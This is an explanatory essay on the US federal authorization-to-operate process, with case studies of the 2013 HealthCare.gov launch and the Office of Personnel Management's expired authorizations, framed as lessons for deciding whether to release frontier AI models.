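# What government system authorization teaches about signing off on frontier AI models

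## How the US government authorizes a computer system

A US federal agency may not run a computer system until a named senior official has signed an authorization to operate (ATO). The signature records that the official knows the system has weaknesses and accepts the remaining risk. Agencies follow this procedure for payroll databases, public websites and military networks. It is one government's way of settling who decides whether to turn on a risky system, on what evidence, and what happens if they are wrong.

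By the time a company finishes a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, its staff have tested it, found safeguards that fail some of the time, and repaired part of what they found. Someone must then make the release decision, which is whether to make the model available outside the laboratory that built it. Whoever approves the release is judging that the remaining risk is tolerable, and if that judgment is bad, much of the harm falls on people who had no say. Laboratories' own policies for this decision, called safety frameworks, are only a few years old. Federal agencies have had detailed guidance on authorization since 2005, so there is a long record of what officials do when a launch date is close and many known flaws remain.

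### Where the requirement comes from

The legal basis for authorization is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, or FISMA. Its key section, *Federal agency responsibilities* in the U.S. Code, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm a breach could cause, including information on contractors' computers. The head must also ensure that senior officials assess that harm, choose an appropriate level of security, "cost-effectively reduce risks to an acceptable level" and periodically test the safeguards. The section does not mention an authorization to operate or name the person who decides whether a given risk is acceptable.

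The requirement for a signature comes from Circular A-130, a set of standing instructions that the White House issues to agencies through its Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under Appendix I of the 2016 version, each agency must designate senior federal officials to formally authorize systems, and must finish an initial authorization before a system becomes operational. The authorization has to rest on "a determination of, and explicit acceptance of, the risk". Accepting a risk means recording a decision to proceed despite it, so simply failing to fix something does not count. Because the requirement is executive policy, OMB could rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

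OMB directs agencies to use a method from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also called Special Publication 800-37 Revision 2, sets out seven steps and assigns each task to a role. Agencies must apply it to ordinary civilian systems unless OMB tells them otherwise. Under OMB's circular, they have latitude in how they apply it, and two agencies may comply with different solutions. NIST's guidelines bind national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve. The armed forces follow their own version, under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). A news list that NIST updated in February 2026 shows no later revision of the 2018 framework.

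### Seven steps for one small website

Suppose an agency wants a typical benefits website, where people can apply for help with their heating bills. Applicants enter their names, Social Security numbers, incomes and bank details. Staff approve or refuse each claim, and every night the site sends a file of approved payments to another agency.

Work starts with the *prepare* step, which NIST added in the 2018 revision. The agency names a system owner, who is responsible for building and running the site, and an authorizing official, who will decide whether it may run. It assesses the risks that the site brings and enters the site in its register of systems. It also draws the authorization boundary, which defines the components and uses that an authorization covers. The web server, the application code and the applicant database are inside the boundary, while the agency's shared login service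 and the other agency's payment computers are outside it. The boundary matters because the official's acceptance covers only what is inside it, and the White House circular requires the official's approval for each connection that crosses it, including the nightly payment file.

To *categorize* the site, staff ask how much damage it would do if someone read its data, altered it or made it unavailable, and they assign an impact level of low, moderate or high. The circular advises agencies to rate most systems that hold personal information moderate or high for confidentiality, and the agency's senior privacy official must approve the result. Suppose the heating site is rated moderate, which determines much of the work that follows.

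In the *select* step, the moderate level comes with a preset list of safeguards, which NIST calls "controls", such as login rules, activity logs and backups. Staff adapt the list to the site and justify every change in writing. They inherit some controls. For example, the shared login service protects dozens of systems, and a different official has already accepted the risk of relying on it. This step produces a security plan and a privacy plan. NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, new guidance released on June 30, 2026, announced a third plan, for supply chain risk, and urged agencies to keep all three in machine-readable form so that officials can work from current data.

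The engineers then *implement* the controls and update the plan wherever what they built differs from it. Next, an independent assessor, a person or firm that had no part in building the site, *assesses* the controls by checking whether each one is installed correctly, works as intended and has the effect the agency wanted. On the heating site the assessor finds three problems: an applicant can see a stranger's claim by changing one number in the web address, nobody reads the activity logs, and a power failure at the site's only data center would take the site down for half a day. The assessor records these in an assessment report, and the system owner draws up a plan of action and milestones, which lists each known weakness with an owner and a date for fixing it. If the engineers repair the web address flaw before launch, the assessor tests it again and adds the new result, but under NIST's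 rules leaves the original finding in place, so anyone who opens the file years later can see what was wrong and when the agency knew.

One weakness is that NIST lets the authorizing official decide how independent the assessor must be, so the quality of the evidence depends in part on the person who will rely on it.

The *authorize* step ends in a signed decision. In the last step, *monitor*, staff watch for changes to the site and its surroundings, retest the controls on a schedule, update the documents and report to the official. They continue until the agency retires the site and disposes of it under a plan. If the monitoring is good enough, it can replace a fixed expiry date. Federal rules call this ongoing authorization.

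### The package and the decision

The system owner compiles the authorization package and submits it. NIST lists what it must hold:

- an executive summary of the main security and privacy risks
- the security and privacy plans, which describe the controls in place or on the way
- the assessment reports, with every control that fell short
- the plan of action and milestones

The official can demand more than the standard contents, such as a contingency plan or a separate risk assessment. The assessment reports are the only standard contents that come from someone outside the project, so an official who skips them and reads the summary is relying on the applicant's own account of the system.

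After receiving the package, the official determines the risk. The agency's chief information security officer takes part, as does the privacy official if the system holds personal data. The official also hears from what NIST calls the risk executive, a person or group that looks across the whole agency and can point out, for instance, that several other systems depend on this one. The official may also question the assessor and the system owner. NIST names four factors to consider (threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact) and tells the official to balance security and privacy against the needs of the mission. It sets no formula or pass mark, and the acceptable level of risk depends on the agency's own tolerance. Two departments could therefore follow the rules and reach opposite decisions on the same package.

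Each weakness then needs a response. For the heating site, the official requires the engineers to fix the web address flaw before launch, gives the owner sixty days to assign someone to the logs, and accepts the half-day outages because a second data center would cost more than they do. The log problem goes into the plan of action and milestones, which the White House circular reserves for weaknesses the agency means to fix. The accepted outage risk stays in the assessment report, and staff are supposed to check now and then whether the threat or the likely damage has changed.

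Residual risk is the risk that remains after the agency has put its safeguards in place. Here it consists of two months of unread logs, occasional website outages and any weaknesses the assessor missed. The official accepts those weaknesses too, even though no document lists them.

The official can now approve, approve with conditions, or refuse. Conditions might cap the number of users, restrict the hours of use, switch off some functions or require extra logging. NIST treats them as terms inside an ordinary authorization to operate (ATO), while the military treats a conditional approval as a separate category. *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework*, published by DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's acquisition staff, lists an "ATO with conditions" alongside the plain ATO, the denial and the interim authorization to test. Under either label, a conditional authorization holds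 only for a set time or while the owner meets the stated terms, and the official has to keep checking that the owner does.

The official denies authorization after finding that the risk is unacceptable and that no immediate step can reduce it enough. The system then stays off or, if it is already running, "all activity is halted", in NIST's words. Denial therefore has far greater consequences for a live system than for one that nobody uses yet. It is seldom meant to be final, because the official or a deputy then works with the owner on a revised plan to correct the deficiencies. The official can also rescind an earlier approval if the owner violates its terms or a federal policy, and letting the monitoring lapse may be reason enough.

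An agency can also approve a system that another agency has already authorized. Its official reads the first agency's package and, if satisfied, signs an "authorization to use" instead of repeating the assessment. This reuse of another agency's assessment or authorization is called reciprocity. The second official still has to make the decision, and NIST gives that official the same level of responsibility as the one who signed first. NIST also expects the second official to ask how old the results are and whether the new setting differs from the old one.

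### How long an authorization lasts

The signed document states the decision, its conditions and a termination date, and may name events that would reopen the decision. The official sets the date and can change it at any time if concerns grow. The authorization expires on that date, and the system then needs a new one. A system under ongoing authorization has a set review frequency instead of a termination date, and the official accepts the risk again at each review.

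Events can force a new decision sooner. NIST's examples include a newly discovered threat, a rise in the number of failed controls, a change in the supply chain, a new mission for the system, and any "significant change", which it defines as one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. A new operating system or a new type of data may qualify. If the heating site began to collect medical records from applicants with health conditions, its authorization would rest on an assessment made before it handled that data. The agency sets its own criteria for significance, and an owner in a hurry has an incentive to argue that a change doesn't meet them.

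The authorization is also reconsidered when the official who signed it leaves. A successor who accepts the recorded risk signs a new decision and becomes accountable for it. One who does not can order a new review or let the authorization continue under new conditions, but not beyond its original end date. In principle, every running system therefore has a current official who has personally accepted its risk.

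### Running a system only to test it

Some faults show up only with real users and real data, so an agency cannot finish testing until the system is in use, but it is not allowed to use the system before testing it. The traditional solution is an interim authorization to test. NIST has retired that name and now describes the same thing as an ATO that lasts only as long as the tests, but the military still uses the name.

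The U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for an Interim Authorization to Test* (2024) allows an official to grant this authorization only when a specific test objective calls for live data or an operational environment. The authorization ends when the testing ends, or after 18 months at the latest. The official still needs an assessor's security assessment report and must decide which of a set of critical controls apply. A full, independent operational test may need an ordinary authorization to operate (ATO) instead if it takes place in the operational environment or on equipment already in the field.

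For the heating site, such a permission might cover two hundred volunteers in one county for six weeks, with extra logging and the payment file switched off. NIST expects a system that is ready for live testing to have many of its controls in place already. The obvious risk is that a test turns into a launch unnoticed, because ending it would mean taking the system away from people who have come to depend on it. The Army's time limit and the rule that ties each permission to particular test objectives both guard against this.

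### Who may sign

The authorizing official has to be a senior figure who controls the system's budget or is responsible for the mission it serves. For the heating site, this would probably be the executive in charge of the heating program. According to the White House circular, the official has to be senior to have enough authority to understand and accept the risks. The circular doesn't give a reason for choosing someone from the mission side rather than the security side, but there is a fair case for doing so. The head of the program loses most if the site fails or never opens, and can find the money to repair it. An equally clear objection is that the same executive has promised the site to somebody by a certain date, and may feel pressure to approve it.

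Only a federal employee can be the authorizing official. NIST calls the role "an inherent U.S. Government function", so a contractor may build, run and assess the system but may not accept its risk. A designated representative may coordinate the work, analyze the package and negotiate with the system owner, but only the official may make the decision and sign it. Several officials may sign jointly, in which case they share the accountability that the procedure otherwise assigns to one named person.

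A few other officials can check the authorizing official. If the authorizing official and the senior privacy official cannot agree on how to protect personal information, the head of the agency decides whether to issue the authorization. An authorizing official who wants to run a moderate-impact system without the encryption the circular requires needs written approval from the chief information officer. The circular's provisions on the authorizing official give the chief information security officer no comparable power. That officer helps analyze the risk, but the authorizing official can sign despite the officer's objections.

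The official who signs an authorization accepts risk on behalf of more than the agency. The basic requirement is item CA-6 in NIST's catalogue of controls, reproduced on CSF Tools' *CA-6* page, and it covers risk to "organizational operations and assets, individuals, other organizations, and the Nation". An earlier federal standard did not include other organizations or the Nation, and NIST records that the control catalogue later extended the official's responsibility to them. The head of a heating program therefore accepts a risk on behalf of every applicant whose bank details are in the database, and on behalf of the country as a whole. Nobody asks the applicants, so their protection is that one identifiable person had to consider them and sign the decision.

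### If the decision turns out badly

FISMA requires agency heads to ensure that "all personnel are held accountable" for complying with the agency's security program. The White House circular makes authorizing officials "responsible and accountable" for the risks of the systems they approve. But neither the U.S. Code section nor the provisions on authorizing officials in the circular and NIST's framework set a fine, dismissal or other personal penalty for a bad acceptance of risk. An agency could still discipline an official under ordinary personnel rules, but it would have trouble showing a breach. The statutory duty is to comply with the program, and an official who reads a complete package and accepts a serious risk in writing has complied, even if the harm later occurs.

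The law does subject agencies to outside scrutiny. An agency must notify committees of Congress within seven days of having good reason to believe that a major incident has occurred. Its annual report must describe the incident, including the risk assessments that officials had carried out beforehand and whether the system met its security requirements at the time. Each year an independent evaluator, normally the agency's inspector general, also tests a sample of the agency's systems. If thieves copied the applicants' bank details during the sixty days in which nobody reads the heating site's logs, investigators would find the assessor's warning, the date set for the repair and the name of the official who let the site open before the repair. The agency head would decide on any consequence for that official, possibly under pressure from Congress.

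## HealthCare.gov, 2013: a launch approved against the security chief's advice

In September 2013 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), had to decide whether to open HealthCare.gov with its security tests unfinished. The website served a health insurance marketplace that CMS ran for 34 states under the Affordable Care Act, and applicants entered their birth dates, Social Security numbers and estimated incomes. Teresa Fryer, the agency's chief information security officer, recommended denying authorization. Marilyn Tavenner, the CMS administrator, signed a six-month authorization on September 27, and the site opened on October 1.

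The record is unusually full because Republicans in the House of Representatives, who opposed the law, spent months investigating the launch. The best source is the House Oversight Committee's *HHS’ Own Security Concerns About HealthCare.gov* (2014), a transcript of Fryer and two HHS officials answering both parties' questions under oath. Press releases from the committee's majority, such as *CMS Officials Launched HealthCare.gov Against Warning of Agency’s Top Cybersecurity Official* (2013), need more caution because they give one party's account and print excerpts from private interviews. Roll Call's *Issa’s Quest Continues to Expose HealthCare.gov Security Gaps* (2013) reported that the chairman's office chose which portions of the interviews to release.

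### From the tests to the signature

MITRE, a nonprofit contractor, was the independent assessor and tested the marketplace system while developers were still building it. Fryer testified that MITRE had to test separate modules in several environments, that test data arrived late, and that most of the effort went into checking whether functions worked, not whether they were secure. Nobody tested the system end to end before launch. MITRE's report, dated October 11, listed 28 vulnerabilities, 19 of them still open, according to *HealthCare.gov Launch* (2014), a fact sheet from the House Oversight Committee's majority.

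On September 10, senior officials from HHS and CMS met to discuss the launch. Frank Baitman, the chief information officer of HHS, raised the possibility of a "beta" launch, a smaller and controlled opening. Baitman later told the committee that he had raised it for discussion, based on private-sector experience, and that it had nothing to do with security. Kevin Charest, Baitman's security chief, remembered it as a recommendation to delay the rollout. CMS said the system would be ready for October 1, and the officials did not pursue the idea.

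Fryer objected on September 20, during a video call with Baitman, Charest and Tony Trenkle, who was the chief information officer of CMS and the authorizing official. Fryer had told Trenkle that she rated the risk as high and recommended denying authorization. By Baitman's account, Trenkle said on the call that neither he nor Fryer was comfortable signing, and both said they would take the decision to Tavenner. Baitman told the deputy secretary of HHS about Fryer's discomfort but did not treat it as a red flag, because a different CMS official handled the site's day-to-day security.

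Three days later, CMS staff briefed Michelle Snyder, the agency's chief operating officer. One slide contained a recommendation to follow a mitigation plan and issue an interim authorization. Fryer, who wasn't at the meeting, had supplied one slide, which listed two high risks. She told investigators that the recommendation was not hers.

At the hearing, a Republican member read aloud another slide, which proposed letting 17 states connect to the system before CMS had finished reviewing their security documents. It also noted that CMS was accepting risk on behalf of the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. Charest had never seen such an arrangement but assumed CMS had discussed it with those agencies. If it had not, CMS was accepting a risk that belonged partly to other departments.

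On September 24, Fryer drafted a memo to Trenkle in which she wrote that there was "no confidence that Personal Identifiable Information will be protected". She never sent it. She testified that she was still checking its contents and that the authorization package it belonged to was no longer going to Trenkle. The same day, Tavenner gave an interview about launch preparations and showed no sign of concern, according to AJMC's *CMS Administrator Touted HealthCare.gov on Eve of Troubled Rollout*.

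On September 27, Tavenner received a memo from James Kerr, who oversaw health plan operations, and Henry Chao, the deputy chief information officer who managed the project day to day. The memo recommended a six-month authorization, and Tavenner signed it.

### Why the administrator signed

*Chief tech officer at HHS resigns* (Hot Air, 2013) quotes a CBS News report in which an HHS spokesman called the site "a high-profile project" that warranted the administrator's signature. Baitman gave a better reason at the House Oversight Committee hearing. He said several parts of CMS had built the system, some of them outside Trenkle's control, so only the administrator could weigh the risk for the whole agency. That fits NIST's preference for an official who is accountable for the mission.

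The timing suggests that the refusals mattered more. Trenkle and Fryer told Baitman in the same conversation about their reluctance and about taking the decision to Tavenner. In an October email that the majority published, a contractor wrote that Fryer would not endorse the authorization, then Trenkle would not, so Tavenner issued a conditional one. None of the three witnesses could recall another authorization that had gone to the head of an agency because both of these officials had declined to sign.

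Trenkle's position is unclear. A Democratic member said Trenkle had recommended approval once the mitigation plan was in place. Fryer, who had heard him express the same concerns she had, said he never told her why he did not sign.

Trenkle, Snyder and Fryer did sign a separate page attached to the memo on September 27. The Associated Press' *HealthCare.gov security issues surface* (2013) quoted the page, in which the officials conceded that the mitigation plan made the website itself no safer to open on October 1. They expected the added protections to lower the risk to the marketplace's wider operations and to ensure complete testing within six months.

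So the three officials signed a page that described the risk but did not commit them to the decision to launch. Fryer told investigators that she had drafted the language herself, that signing it meant acknowledging the level of risk, and that she had made her disagreement clear at the time. But the page did not record her disagreement, and a reader could easily have taken the security chief's signature for consent.

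### What the signers knew

Tavenner knew from the memo that testing was incomplete and that her staff rated the resulting uncertainty as a high risk. It is unclear whether she knew that her security chief had recommended a denial. Fryer, Baitman and Charest testified that they had not briefed her, and Fryer did not know whether Trenkle had passed her recommendation on. Kathleen Sebelius, the secretary of HHS, told Congress in November that nobody had suggested the risks outweighed the importance of going ahead. But Fryer had suggested in September that they did, and Sebelius's deputy had heard of her discomfort.

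Chao, however, recommended the authorization. Committee staff showed him a September 3 memo in which Trenkle had authorized a key component of the marketplace despite at least two high-risk findings. Chao had not received a copy. According to Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show*, he said he would have mentioned those risks in the September 27 memo if he had known about them, and he called the procedure "fairly nonstandard". He also said that he had not written much of the memo he signed, and he named Fryer as its author. Fryer disputed this, testifying that Trenkle was drafting the risk decision memo and claiming authorship only of the acknowledgment page.

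Chao must have known about the gaps in testing, since his own memo described them. But he made his recommendation without having received the list of specific flaws that testers had already found in one component. Such a list belongs in the authorization package.

### How missing tests became a mitigation plan

CBS News' *HealthCare.gov had "inherent security risks" 4 days before launch* sets out the memo's argument. The system had to pass a security control assessment before it could operate, but the assessors had only partly completed one because of "system readiness issues". The untested parts created uncertainty that "can be deemed as a high risk". CMS therefore had to accept and mitigate that risk to support the marketplace's first day of operations.

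In the third step, the memo relabels the unfinished assessment as a risk. An unfinished assessment is an unmet requirement, and the obvious response is to finish it. Calling the gap a risk allowed Tavenner to accept it like any other. The final step also takes the opening date as given, so postponing the launch never appears as an option.

Relabeling also hid how different this risk was from an ordinary finding. MITRE normally rated a specific vulnerability "high" if exploiting it would cause substantial harm to the agency. The memo used the same word for a lack of information. The true risk could have been small or very large, and nobody at CMS knew which.

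The mitigation plan called for a dedicated security team, weekly progress reports, frequent scanning, and a full assessment in a stable environment within 60 to 90 days of launch. Fryer said the weekly scans went beyond normal best practice, but testified that "you can't mitigate unknown risks". Charest agreed that he knew of no way to mitigate a specific unknown risk, but said that layers of defense and constant monitoring can limit the damage from flaws nobody has found. Monitoring might help CMS catch an intruder who used an undiscovered flaw, but it would not reveal the flaw beforehand, so the first applicants depended on CMS noticing an attack in time.

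None of the conditions in the published accounts reduced exposure by capping the number of users or switching off functions. Tavenner limited how long the authorization lasted and demanded more testing, but the site opened to everyone at once.

### What happened after the launch

The site performed badly from the first day, mostly because of software bugs and a lack of capacity. Those failures were separate from the security risk that Tavenner had accepted, although both came from building in a hurry.

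In an interview on December 17, Fryer said that the latest round of tests had produced two new high findings. One traced back to an incident in November. According to the majority's fact sheet, a problem of this kind disclosed a user's personal information to someone else. Fryer could not say whether either flaw had been present since October 1 or whether the September tests should have covered them.

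MITRE finished the promised assessment on December 18, 78 days after launch and within the deadline. Fryer told the January hearing that it was a full end-to-end test in a stable environment and had left no high findings open. She said she would recommend a new authorization when the first one expired in March. Twelve days later, in the House Oversight Committee's *A Roadmap for Hackers?* (2014), Darrell Issa, the committee's Republican chairman, disputed her account, saying MITRE had been unable to test half of the site's functions. The committee then closed the hearing to the public, so the open record contains Fryer's sworn account and Issa's contradiction of it, but no evidence that settles which is correct.

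The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is a more neutral judge. Its report *Healthcare.gov* (2014, GAO-14-730) found that the site had launched with incomplete security plans, incomplete tests and no alternate processing site to take over after a major disruption. A year later, CMS had fixed only some of these problems. The auditors also found weak password controls, inconsistent software patching and a badly configured administrative network. They traced the problems partly to the lack of a shared understanding of who was responsible for security. For example, GAO's Gregory Wilshusen told a September 2014 House Oversight Committee hearing, *Examining Obamacare's Failures in Security, Accountability, and Transparency* (2015), that CMS had named one contractor as responsible for securing a firewall. That contractor said the job belonged to another,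 whose contract did not mention it.

ThinkAdvisor (2014) reports that HHS told GAO that outside firms had completed their testing before launch and that no high-risk problems remained open. GAO rejected the conclusion that CMS had taken no significant risk, because MITRE had never been able to test all the controls in one complete version of the system. A lack of open high-risk findings is weak evidence of security when the assessor could not test the whole system.

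The known harm was limited. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2016, GAO-16-265) counted 316 security incidents affecting the site and its supporting systems between October 2013 and March 2015. Most involved events such as outsiders probing the systems without getting in, or staff sending sensitive information to the wrong recipient. None included evidence that an outside attacker had compromised sensitive data. An intruder placed malicious software on a test server in July 2014, but federal investigators found no sign that it had exposed personal information. However, Wilshusen testified that CMS had told GAO of 13 incidents in which personal information was disclosed, and he attributed them to a technical glitch that showed one consumer's information to another.

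### Did the process work?

Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the committee, argued that it did. Employees raised concerns, CMS answered them with a mitigation plan and carried it out, and no attacker stole anyone's data. Waylon Krush, whose security company worked for HHS, took a similar view. He told NPR that officials "get to make those decisions and those tradeoffs" and called the risk "pretty low" (carried by NHPR as *Add Security To The List Of HealthCare.gov Tech Issues*). The benefit was also large. HHS OIG's *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Finance* (2016) reports that 5.4 million people had selected a plan through the federal marketplace by the end of the first enrollment period.

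The best evidence for this view is that the authorization made people follow up after launch. It set a date for the missing test and created a team to make sure the test happened, and the official who had opposed the launch was satisfied with the result. Because the risk was in writing, members of Congress could confront Sebelius with it within weeks. The absence of a known breach is weaker evidence. Nobody knew on September 27 how dangerous the untested parts were, and a good outcome doesn't show that accepting them was a sound decision.

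The other reading is that the launch date had already left officials no real choice. The law required the marketplaces to be operating by January 1, 2014. According to GAO, CMS itself had set the enrollment period that began on October 1, though Sebelius said the law required that date. Charest called it "just a date in a project plan", but it had become very hard to move. In July, Chao reminded his team by email that he and Tavenner had told Congress under oath that they would meet it. By August the security decision had slipped to the eve of the launch, according to an inspector general's report cited in Healthcare Innovation's *Top CMS IT Official Resigns* (2013). That left CMS no time to repeat a failed test.

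Officials could still refuse in a narrow sense, since Fryer recommended refusal and Trenkle did not sign. Fryer also testified that nobody had told her the law required an October launch. But their reluctance only sent the document to someone else, who had publicly promised the launch date. Fryer proposed no alternative date and said that was not her job. The December test took place 78 days after launch. If CMS had waited that long to open the site, it would still have met the legal deadline, but people would have had only two weeks to enroll before January.

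The deadline explains the decision to launch better than Cummings's account does. The public record doesn't show that anyone offered Tavenner a delay or a limited opening as an alternative to signing. The authorization influenced how CMS managed the risk afterward, but there is no sign that it affected whether or when the site opened. Issa complained in January that the law set "no standard other than the acceptance of risk", which was an accurate description of the rules.

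Trenkle left CMS for the private sector in November 2013. Tavenner was still its administrator when she testified before the committee the following September.

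## The Office of Personnel Management, 2014 to 2017: systems running without authorization

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the federal government's personnel records, handles retirement benefits and runs background checks for security clearances. In 2014 it was using 11 major systems whose authorizations had expired. Its inspector general advised the director to consider shutting down such systems, and she declined. The next year OPM disclosed two data thefts that together affected 22.1 million people, though the testimony does not show that the lapsed authorizations let the thieves in. OPM extended the expired authorizations with a single memo and, a year later, replaced them in a rush.

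HealthCare.gov's six-month authorization required CMS to test the system again by a set date, and CMS did. OPM let authorizations expire and kept the systems running, which shows that an end date does little unless the agency acts on it.

### The audit of November 2014

OPM's inspector general has a separate staff of auditors, who carry out the yearly security review that FISMA requires. They can inspect records, make recommendations and publish their findings, but they cannot order anyone to turn off a system.

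The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) reported that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems, or 23 percent, were operating without a valid authorization. OPM required a new authorization every three years, and 21 systems were due for one that year, so the 11 that missed the deadline were about half of those due. Both 47 and 21 have since been cited as the total.

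Mixing up the totals makes the lapse look much larger. At a June 2015 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *OPM* (2016), Representative Steve Russell spoke of "11 of the 21 systems" and then asked whether the agency had planned to leave half its systems unprotected.

The 11 systems also differed greatly in importance. Five belonged to the chief information officer, whose office was responsible for the agency's security. Two of those five were support systems that together hosted more than 65 percent of the systems OPM operated itself. Two more of the 11 belonged to the office in charge of background investigations, where the auditors warned that a weakness could have national security implications. By contrast, another of the 11 was a database for tracking audit recommendations, which held no personal information. Michael Esser, the assistant inspector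 general for audits, acknowledged in his *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015) that his own office was one of its owners.

The auditors blamed the lapses on program offices that started the work too late, did not budget for the contractors they needed, or did not follow the agency's templates. The finished packages were generally satisfactory. The three-year authorizations for the 11 late systems expired before anyone had decided whether the risk was still acceptable, and there were no consequences.

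The auditors recommended that OPM make a valid authorization part of the performance standards for each system's owner, and that the director "consider shutting down" systems that lacked one. In its written reply to the second recommendation, OPM promised that managers would keep authorizations current with "no interruptions to OPM's mission and operations". The agency also denied that the lapses amounted to a material weakness, the more serious of the grades the auditors used.

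### Why the systems stayed on

Katherine Archuleta, the director, told the June 2015 hearing that "it was my decision" not to shut the systems down. She said she had to make sure retirees received their benefits and employees got paid. In its summary of the hearing, the House Oversight Committee called this a conscious decision to ignore repeated warnings. The decision was certainly conscious, but "ignore" is less fair, because the auditors had noted in the same 2014 report that OPM was hiring security staff and putting them under central control.

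Archuleta's case against shutdowns was strongest for the two support systems. Shutting down both would have stopped about two-thirds of the systems OPM ran, unless staff could first move them elsewhere. Without the investigation systems, clearances would presumably have stalled across the government. But few people outside OPM would have noticed if the audit tracker had been shut down for a month. The auditors had asked the director only to consider shutdowns, so she was free to decide system by system. She did not weigh the systems separately in her testimony, nor did the agency in its written reply.

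Donna Seymour, the chief information officer, offered a different defense. She called an authorization "merely the documentation" of a system's controls and their effectiveness, and said the controls could exist without it. They can, since a firewall keeps working after a system's authorization expires. In the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015), the auditors conceded that a system without an authorization is not necessarily insecure. But they said it is at significantly higher risk of containing unidentified weaknesses, because the assessment required for authorization almost always finds serious problems. Seymour's description also left out the acceptance of risk, which the White House circular requires an authorization to contain.

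Esser testified that the owners of unauthorized systems faced "essentially no consequences" beyond a mention in a public audit. Seymour disagreed, but when a member pressed her to name a consequence, she cited OPM's quarterly reports to the White House budget office.

By that office's own rules, a system without a valid authorization should not be in operation. But the decision to switch one off lay with the agency that depended on it, and the official responsible for security also owned five of the unauthorized systems. System owners know that a threat to stop retirement benefits over late paperwork is not believable. A bad performance review is a much smaller penalty, but an agency can actually impose it. By late 2015, Seymour's office said it had adopted performance standards of this kind for its own project managers, though not yet for those elsewhere in OPM.

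### The breaches disclosed in 2015

In April 2015, OPM detected an intrusion that had begun the year before. Investigators concluded that the intruders had very probably removed the personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees, including unencrypted Social Security numbers. In May, the investigators found that the intruders had probably also reached systems that held background investigations. Applicants for a security clearance fill out a 127-page online form that asks about their relatives, friends, foreign contacts, finances and arrests.

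The breaches exposed the data of 22.1 million people in all, according to FedScoop's *Audit*. Nextgov's *2 Years After Massive Breach, OPM Isn't Sufficiently Vetting IT Systems* attributed the theft of the clearance documents to hackers linked to the Chinese government.

The Washington Times (2015) reported that the hackers had used the systems that Archuleta had declined to shut down. The transcript of the June 16 hearing does not establish this, because no witness named the breached systems or compared them with the auditors' list. Two of the 11 unauthorized systems belonged to the background investigations office, so an overlap is plausible. However, Sylvia Burns, the Department of the Interior's chief information officer, testified that the intruders had reached OPM data in one of the department's data centers. Nobody at the hearing said which OPM system that data belonged to or whether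 that system's authorization was current.

Even a confirmed overlap would not show that the lapses caused the thefts. A new assessment would have prevented them only if it had found the weakness the intruders used and OPM had fixed it in time. Esser said in his opening remarks that his office believed years of poor management had ultimately led to the breaches. But when a member asked whether any of the specific failings had led to them, he said he did not know exactly how the breach had occurred.

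The auditors also found that none of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with a government identity card. That requirement would have made a stolen password insufficient on its own, and Andy Ozment, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, testified that the intruders had obtained a user's credentials. The auditors discovered this weakness without waiting for anyone to renew an authorization. It is a likelier contributor to the attack than the expired approvals, but the testimony does not prove that either one contributed, and the auditors later wrote that the attack may have been impossible to prevent.

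Archuleta also said that the intruders were already in the network when the auditors made their recommendation in November 2014. If so, a shutdown could not have kept them out. It might still have cut them off from data they had not yet taken, but her testimony was too vague about when the breach happened to show how much data that was.

### One memo for every expired system

In April 2015, the month OPM detected the intrusion, Seymour issued a memo extending every system authorization that had expired or was due to expire through September 2016. This solved the problem on paper, and Archuleta could tell the June hearing that "all of our systems are now authorized".

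The auditors did not accept the extensions as valid. In their November 2015 report, they wrote that the number of unauthorized systems could reach 23, about half of the agency's major systems, if OPM kept the freeze on new authorizations through September 2016.

OPM justified the extension by saying it planned to move every system to a new network, where each would need a new authorization anyway. The auditors expected the move to take at least five years, enough time for nearly two full rounds of authorization. The extension would have made sense if the move had been a few months away. OPM later scrapped the original plan, and many of the systems stayed on the old network.

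The agency also described the extension as a "risk-based cost-effective decision". The auditors replied that it could not have been risk-based, because the chief information officer's staff had not assessed the systems' risks. The 2013 CMS memo had at least described the missing tests. OPM also could not rely on continuous monitoring in place of renewals, because the auditors rated its monitoring program at the lowest of five levels. Only 30 of 46 systems had received adequate security testing that year.

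The auditors again advised OPM to consider shutting systems down. This time OPM partly agreed, and promised a policy under which officials would document any decision to keep a system running when its authorization expired. The auditors replied that if the director kept the systems running without an assessment, she should formally record the decision. By then the two sides were disputing how to document the exception rather than whether to turn anything off.

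### The authorization sprint

In fiscal year 2016 OPM reversed course and began an "authorization sprint" to bring every system back into compliance. The agency planned to finish in 30 days, but the work took far longer. Federal News Network reported that the annual audit in November 2016 still found 18 major systems without a current authorization, although Esser acknowledged that OPM was taking the matter seriously again. By March 2017, staff had prepared packages for all 28 systems whose authorizations had expired, and a senior official had signed for each of the agency's systems.

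The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017) examines what those signatures were based on. It concentrates on the agency's main network, which hosts many of its other systems and supplies some of their safeguards. A weak assessment of the network therefore undermined the authorizations of the systems that relied on it.

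OPM gave the independent assessor seven days to test the network. The security plan the assessor received was about a year out of date and did not describe the authorization boundary or the state of each control in enough detail. Staff explained controls in interviews, but the assessor had no time to collect the evidence and did not test several data centers. The assessment also excluded software on the network's servers. OPM said the authorizations of other systems covered that software, and the auditors accepted this for some programs but not for the tools that monitored the network's security.

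Even in this limited test, the assessor found that 202 of 334 controls were unsatisfied or only partly satisfied. These findings should have gone into a plan of action and milestones, but OPM could not produce one during the audit. The list it supplied afterward contained 15 of the assessor's 66 findings.

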